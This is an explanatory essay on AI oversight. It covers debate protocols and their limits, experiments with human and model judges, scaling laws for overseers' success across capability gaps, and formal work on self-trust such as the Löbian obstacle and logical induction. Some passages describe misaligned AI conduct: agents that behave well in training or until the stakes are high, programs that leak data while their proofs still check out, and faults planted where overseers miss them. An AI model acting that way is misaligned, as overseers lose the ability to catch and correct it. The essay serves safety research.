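1. Alice states how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false.
2. Bob points to a half with a false count, and Alice divides that half in two.
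3. After about 20 divisions, they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge settles a claim about a million numbers by doing some addition and testing one number for primality. Each doubling of the range adds only one step to the debate.

The general argument matches each way of judging to a level of computational difficulty. A judge working alone can answer the questions she can solve in polynomial time. If one agent offers an answer with evidence, she can handle any question whose correct answer has evidence she can check. With two agents, she can also settle whether some proposal survives every objection, and each further turn adds another layer of reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both agents play perfectly, she can settle every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds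 that the number of places in the transcript she must inspect grows only logarithmically with the length of the question, so squaring the length roughly doubles that number.

A single prover can also prove any claim in PSPACE, but Shamir's protocol for this requires rewriting the whole computation as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. Debate's advantage is that it can treat the judgement as a step that the judge carries out if a dispute reaches it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to give single-prover protocols the same ability by extending efficient ones to computations that consult an outside source of answers.

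Irving and colleagues stress that their complexity results are only analogies. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake on the last step.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and without unlimited computing power he may not. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Exactly one range contains the smaller factor, but finding that range could take longer than the age of the universe. If Bob picks a range at random, he is right one time in ten. If Alice divides the chosen range in the same way at each further level, he picks correctly at all five levels only one time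 in 100,000, so he almost always loses even though he knows that the argument is false.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

One response is to make Alice write out her entire argument, so that Bob can go through it until he reaches a step that doesn't follow. In the example, Alice would have to write out every division, which she can't do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that with this kind of protocol, an honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays constant however large the problem is, so a person could judge a long contract by reading a few of its sentences. The result also covers judges whose answers vary at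 random. But the debater must be able to write the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a large program, this means documenting how and why every piece works.

Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice skip most of that detail and relieves Bob of having to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
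2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If Alice called his earlier probability too high or too low, she gains if the new ones bear her out and loses if they contradict her.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

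In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.9, but Alice's main claim, that all ten subclaims are true, has a probability of 0. If she picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so she can't expect to profit.

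### What the new protocol assumes

Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument by giving low probabilities to true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

One example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Many mathematical proofs and plans are more like the chain.

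If Alice can solve every subclaim and her argument is stable through d levels, she can average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers correctly only a fraction a of the time, a suitable Bob can hold her average to

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η shrinks as Bob does more computing. So training that maximises Alice's score should lead her to answer correctly. When no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still protects against false ones.

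Bob can need a lot of computation, because the amount grows with 1/η². At ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest score is 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, 1/η² is about 1.7 billion. Another factor, 2^(3q), depends on the number of subclaims q and rises from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The theorem describes how computation grows, not how much a real system would need, but it shows why the protocol needs few levels and few subclaims at each. The protocol beats checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, which excludes the chain, where ρ equals q.

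These results are also weaker than Freivalds' guarantee, because they limit Alice's average error rate over a range of questions and assume that the final human judgement is correct. Three of the present authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by redefining stability.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could withhold pixels but could not lie about them, which made the judge's task easier than in most real disputes.

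Later experiments used arguments in ordinary language. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews two studies from 2022 in which people debated and other people judged, and neither found that debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues cite more favourable results. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that language models trained only to be persuasive helped both human and model judges.

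In most of these experiments, the judge answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not necessarily reason better, and they could settle a point by quoting the text. According to the 2025 review, when the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did no significantly better than asking the weak model directly. In another experiment, training models by having them debate copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent. The evidence is therefore weakest for the situation debate is meant to handle, in which the judge has all the facts but reasons less well than the debaters. Any models used in the experiments were also much weaker than those of 2026.

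### Oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models how an overseer's chance of success falls as the capability gap grows. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives each player's expected score. A player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. Each AI system has a general rating and separate ratings for overseeing and for being overseen. The two separate ratings rise with general ability, except where a system is too weak to play or too strong to improve.

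The study fits this model to four games. At a general gap of 400 points, it estimates these success rates for oversight:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for planted faults | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

If success means catching bad work, a success rate of 10 per cent is a false-pass rate of 90 per cent. At that rate, even checking every task would not deter cheating in the inspection game from the earlier sections. At a success rate of 51.7 per cent, checking 39 per cent of tasks would be enough. The estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems.

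These rates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Nesting narrows the gap at each step but adds steps that can fail. If the rules of a game favour the overseer by 400 points and every step must succeed, a single step across a gap of 400 succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 each succeed 76 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent overall, while four steps of 100 succeed 52 per cent of the time overall. If the rules favoured neither side, nesting would lower the overall success rate.

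### Checking outside mathematics and code

Questions about matrix products, divisors and primes have exact answers. It is less clear whether a weaker party can check a business plan or legal advice.

The optimistic case is that difficult disputes often come down to something simple. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can't judge a move by a champion Go program, but can have a second copy of the program play against it and count the score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two agents arguing about a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to how one library function behaves, and then to which version of the library the company uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code. People can also recognise good writing or a good holiday more easily than they can write well or plan a good holiday.

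However, a fault is usually easier to demonstrate than the absence of faults. A critic can refute "this contract is safe" with one bad clause, but someone who finds no bad clause may have missed one. Some facts, such as next year's demand for a product, are also unknown to everyone, so two agents can't settle a dispute about them by revealing the answer. Even for code, the students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted almost half of the trained model's faulty programs.

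People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. Suppose a person runs twenty rounds of a test in which each round exposes a false claim half the time, and she overlooks one exposure in ten. If her oversights are independent, a false claim survives about six times in a million. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that she has misunderstood the test, a false claim can survive 10 per cent of the time, however many rounds she runs. False alarms also add up over the twenty rounds, so if she wrongly sees a failure in 5 per cent of rounds, she will reject a true claim 64 per cent of the time.

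A weaker verifier can probably check a stronger agent's answers on tasks where a dispute can be narrowed to a fact that someone can look up or a step that someone can repeat. Most professional work involves some disputes of this kind, but it also involves judgements that remain hard however finely an agent divides them. Neither the theorems nor the experiments show that a weaker verifier can check those judgements.

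### A verified answer from an unverified agent

A person with an exact verifier needs to trust the agent much less. If checking is free and she has time to redo rejected work, the worst the agent can do on the task itself is make her lose the cost of delegating, which leaves her with 5 instead of 6.

The verifier learns little about the agent from an accepted proof. Soundness holds against every prover, so the proof is equally good whether the agent is honest or hostile. If a misaligned agent would prove its answers as often as an aligned one, even a thousand valid proofs are no evidence about the agent's aims.

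The proof also covers only the claim being proved. An agent can prove that a program sorts a list correctly even if the program also sends the list to a stranger. If several answers are correct, the agent can choose the one that suits it. An agent that acts in the world can also do harm before it returns an answer. Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action, but the judge must then be able to foresee what the action will do.

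Debate is meant mainly for training. After training, the agent can state its answer with no opponent or judge. The user has an unverified answer from an agent that learned to win debates, and she has to assume that it behaves the same way outside a debate. If the agent can tell training from use, this assumption may fail for the same reasons that a passed test can mislead. She can keep the protection by running a debate each time she needs an answer, but this requires a second agent and some of her time.

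## Can a reasoner justifiably trust a stronger one?

A person who can't check an agent's answers has to trust how the agent reaches them. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents mathematically, ask when this kind of trust is justified. They usually start with an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself or build a more capable successor. This agent knows its own design exactly and can give the successor its own aims. Someone relying on an AI system has neither advantage, so her problem is harder.

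### Trust without prediction

A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well by making those moves herself. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but she may be able to predict the result. For example, if her opponent has a much higher Elo rating, she can expect to lose even if she can't foresee any of the moves.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable agent from general facts about how it chooses, without knowing in advance what it will do. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting characters more intelligent than their author. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) made it a requirement. As *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains, a theory of trust must allow for a truster who can't predict what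 the trustee will do and must rely on these general facts instead.

A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. The name comes from picturing successive versions of the agent as identical tiles covering a floor.

### Löb's theorem

One general fact that might justify trust is that the trustee acts only on proofs. Let S be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough to describe its own proofs. Write □φ for "S proves φ". Someone who trusts S believes, for every statement φ, that

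□φ → φ,

or "if S proves φ, then φ is true". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S itself can prove this only for statements it already proves:

if S proves (□φ → φ), then S proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then φ":

1. If S proves L, then S also proves that it has done so. Combining these two facts, S proves φ. S can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
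2. By assumption, S proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
4. S can therefore prove □L, and with □L → φ it proves φ.

If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, a system that proved □φ → φ would also prove φ. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) draws the same conclusion from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

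### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this theorem to an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action meets its goal. Suppose the bill-paying agent makes a payment only if S proves that the payment is safe. Its developer offers a faster version that follows the same rule, and the old version must decide whether to install it. By its own rule, it needs a proof in S that the new version's payments will be safe:

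1. The old version can prove that the new one will make a payment b only if S proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs □(b is safe) → b is safe.
3. It can't foresee which payments the new version will make, so it needs this for every possible b.
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove the statement in step 2 only for payments that it can also prove safe directly. If S proved it for every b, S would prove every payment safe, including the dangerous ones.

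So the old version can't approve the new one, even though both follow the same rule. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, would also prevent the old version from approving an exact copy of itself.

This obstacle differs from Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that works for every program, because the old version knows exactly how the new program works. Its refusal is not evidence that the new version is unsafe. An engineer who believes that S is reliable could install the new version without contradiction, because she isn't limited to what S can prove.

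### Weaker successors

The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let S₁ be S₀ with the added axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same axiom about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁ can then approve a successor that uses S₀.

Under this approach, however, each successor must trust less than its predecessor. An agent that starts with S₃₆₅ and replaces itself every day will reach S₀ after a year and be unable to approve another replacement. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

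Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe parametric polymorphism, which lets every successor use the same system. In this system, the symbol κ stands for an unspecified whole number. The trust axiom is that if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent's goal is that its next κ payments are safe. It makes one payment and then hands over to a successor with the same goal. When the successor proves that its next κ payments will be safe, the agent can conclude that the next κ − 1 will be. Adding the agent's own payment brings the total to κ. The successor can reason in the same way about its own successor, so the handovers can continue indefinitely.

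This avoids Löb's theorem because κ might be 0, in which case the axiom guarantees nothing. The system can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since it could then prove that all its proofs of statements without κ were sound. The drawback is that the agent has to state its goal in terms of κ, so it can guarantee safety for an unspecified number of steps but not forever.

### Probabilistic reflection

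Another way round is to give up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz ask how much a system that assigns probabilities to statements can know about those probabilities. Their principle is that for any statement φ and any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. (This is not the Reflection principle for deferring to an expert.)

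A self-referential sentence shows why a system cannot have exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Let D be true if and only if the probability the system assigns to D is below 0.7. If the system knew the probability was below 0.7, it would know D was true and should assign it 1, which is not below 0.7. If it knew the probability was 0.7 or more, it would know D was false and should assign it 0, which is below 0.7. Under the principle, the system can assign D exactly 0.7. It then knows that the probability is extremely close to 0.7, but not whether it is below 0.7.

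Christiano and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist, but Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation could produce them. The principle also concerns what a system knows about its beliefs, and a system can know exactly how confident it is without any reason to think that confidence is justified.

### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. For example, it might give a probability of 0.1 to the billionth digit of π being 7 until it computes the digit. It revises its probabilities each day as it receives more proofs.

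These probabilities act as prices for bets. They must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The inductor can make mistakes, as long as no such trader could exploit them forever.

Several kinds of self-trust follow from this condition. In the long run, the inductor's estimate of a quantity today matches what it expects to estimate later. If it knows what probability it will later give a statement, it learns to adopt that probability now.

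The main self-trust theorem covers cases where the inductor doesn't know its later probability. Let φₙ be a series of statements that a program can list efficiently, pₙ a series of thresholds that a program can compute efficiently, and f(n) a day later than n, such as 2n. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).

Eₙ is the inductor's estimate on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Iₙ is a continuous test of whether the inductor's probability for φₙ on day f(n) will exceed pₙ. It is 0 if that probability is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by at least a chosen margin, and rises linearly in between. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

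Suppose φₙ is "program n never overpays a bill" and the threshold is 0.7. Today the inductor assigns a 0.5 chance that its later probability for φₙ will be clearly above 0.7, and a 0.5 chance that it will be below. The theorem then requires it to assign at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, apart from the vanishing error, to the later probability being high and the program never overpaying. So, conditional on its later probability being high, its current probability that the program never overpays should be at least 0.7. This has the same form as Total Trust, the condition for deferring to an expert, with the later inductor as the expert.

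The blur is necessary because of sentences like D. If D is true exactly when its later probability is below 0.7, then learning that this probability is slightly above 0.7 would show that D is false. With the blur, a probability just above the threshold gets very little weight, so the theorem still holds. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs.

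The guarantee puts no bound on how long the error takes to become small. It barely constrains later probabilities that the inductor is almost certain it will never assign, because both sides of the inequality are then close to zero. It also covers only the same inductor's later beliefs, not the beliefs of a different reasoner or the actions of either.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Abram Demski's research aims at human trust in AI but starts with an agent's trust in itself. He chose this starting point because self-trust is the simpler case, though already difficult, according to *Abram Demski*, a description of his work from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

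Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify the trustee when given the chance. They apply this definition to an AI system deciding whether to keep its own safeguards, to a person relying on an AI, and to an AI that leaves people free to correct it or shut it down.

This definition is stricter than the delegation threshold. The person in the delegation example would use an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if she could raise its success rate to 90 per cent without giving anything up, she would, so by this definition she doesn't trust it. Whether she trusts it also depends on which modifications she can make. If she could only replace its choices with worse ones of her own, she would leave it alone, and so would trust it.

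An agent that follows the usual theories of rational choice doesn't always trust its future self. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it knew this before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself to pay.

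Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to deal with such cases. An agent using UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It therefore pays the $10 and does not need to rewrite itself.

### The theorem in *Understanding Trust*

An agent using one version of updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself if its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. But they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has already made all its later decisions and so doesn't need to trust its future self.

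They therefore turn to an older version, UDT 1.0, which chooses each action only when it is needed. On observing o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

E(payoff | I do a when I observe o),

where E uses the agent's original probabilities.

This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice was red, it presses red. It may then end up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

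The main theorem rules out such cases with five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- **Fairness.** Modifying a later choice is worth as much as only pretending to modify it, if the agent would make that choice anyway.
- **Faith in its own maximising.** The agent expects at least as much from leaving a later choice to its own calculation of the best combination of actions as from the best combination it could specify now.
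- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with its best present action.
- **Knowledge of its procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.

Under these assumptions, no self-modifying action has a higher expected payoff than the best ordinary action. Suppose the agent could fix one of its later choices now. Fairness implies that this is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later action. Because the agent has faith in its own maximising, it expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later choice to the calculation of the best combination. Coordination implies that UDT 1.0 will make the same choice without being forced. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it gains nothing by fixing the choice.

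The theorem meets the requirement of Vingean reflection because the agent doesn't have to predict its later actions. But it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so the agent might still make a modification that doesn't affect its expected payoff. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent's aims are good. An agent that met the assumptions but had harmful aims would have no reason to change those aims either.

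### How much the assumptions demand

Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and identify the faith assumption as a weakness. Under this assumption, an agent that values fixing "pay" now at 6 and fixing "hold" at 5 must value "whichever my later calculation favours" at 6 or more. If the agent allowed for mistakes in that calculation and valued the last option at 5.8, it would prefer to fix "pay" now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost breaks the Vingean requirement.

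An unsigned online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. If the agent undervalues its later calculation by at most ε, modifying itself can look better by at most ε, which is 0.2 in the example. This follows from the original proof because the other steps don't enlarge the error. The note also claims that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but its argument needs further conditions on the agent and its decisions.

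The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect to relax them considerably, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never gets to see all the consequences.

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class that always work as intended. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this distinction. Any action may disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent itself estimates the chance of that happening.

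This is closer to the position of a software agent. Opening an email or running a stranger's program might change how the agent makes decisions, even though it isn't meant to. Suppose the agent expects its later decisions to be worth 50 if undisturbed and nothing if disrupted. If opening an attachment has a 2 per cent chance of disrupting them, the risk lowers their expected value by 1, so the agent should open the attachment only if the contents are worth more than 1. An agent that didn't trust its later decisions would have less reason to protect them. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement on the first.

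### From self-trust to trust in AI

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a person and an AI, because it concerns one agent at different moments, with the same probabilities and payoffs throughout. To use it in the delegation example, the person would need to know that the agent maximises her payoff according to her own probabilities, which is much of what she is trying to find out.

UDT's reliance on original probabilities causes another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that UDT requires an agent's earlier self to foresee every situation, which may be impossible for a realistic agent. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so decisions based on them might be terrible. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that having to supply these probabilities is a serious drawback when modelling trust between people and AI systems, which may not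 share the same concepts.

Demski and colleagues suggest that an agent could use what it learns later whenever doing so would have been a good policy. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, h. Paying is then worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this reasoning to an agent that learns by thinking for longer.

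### Are the results too idealised?

One objection is that none of this helps anyone decide whether to trust a real AI system. A language model doesn't act on proofs or follow UDT 1.0, and nobody could confirm that it meets the theorem's assumptions. Demski and colleagues largely agree. They write that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice, and they expect even the improved versions they hope for to be very unrealistic. Demski has also said he can imagine researchers completely solving the problem of AI systems trusting themselves without learning much about when people should trust AI.

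He replies, in his research description for MATS, that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it works. The best existing arguments, both for and against the safety of AI, are still highly informal. A formal argument for safety still needs assumptions, but it can show exactly which ones. He therefore starts with simplifying assumptions and plans to replace them with more realistic ones. He also argues that experiments alone are a weaker guide for intelligent agents than for other systems, because an intelligent agent can deliberately break a pattern that has held until now, for example by behaving well only until the stakes are high enough.

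Another objection is that developers could avoid the problem by building systems that never change their own learning algorithm. Demski answers that developers who don't understand what a trained system has learned can't rule out that it contains something with its own preferences about self-improvement.

These replies are good reasons to do the research, but they don't make the current theorems a basis for trusting any particular system. Demski has partly changed direction in response to this gap. According to MATS, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling what happens in AI companies. His new model has two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and he asks when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this because it applies only to an inductor's own later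 beliefs.
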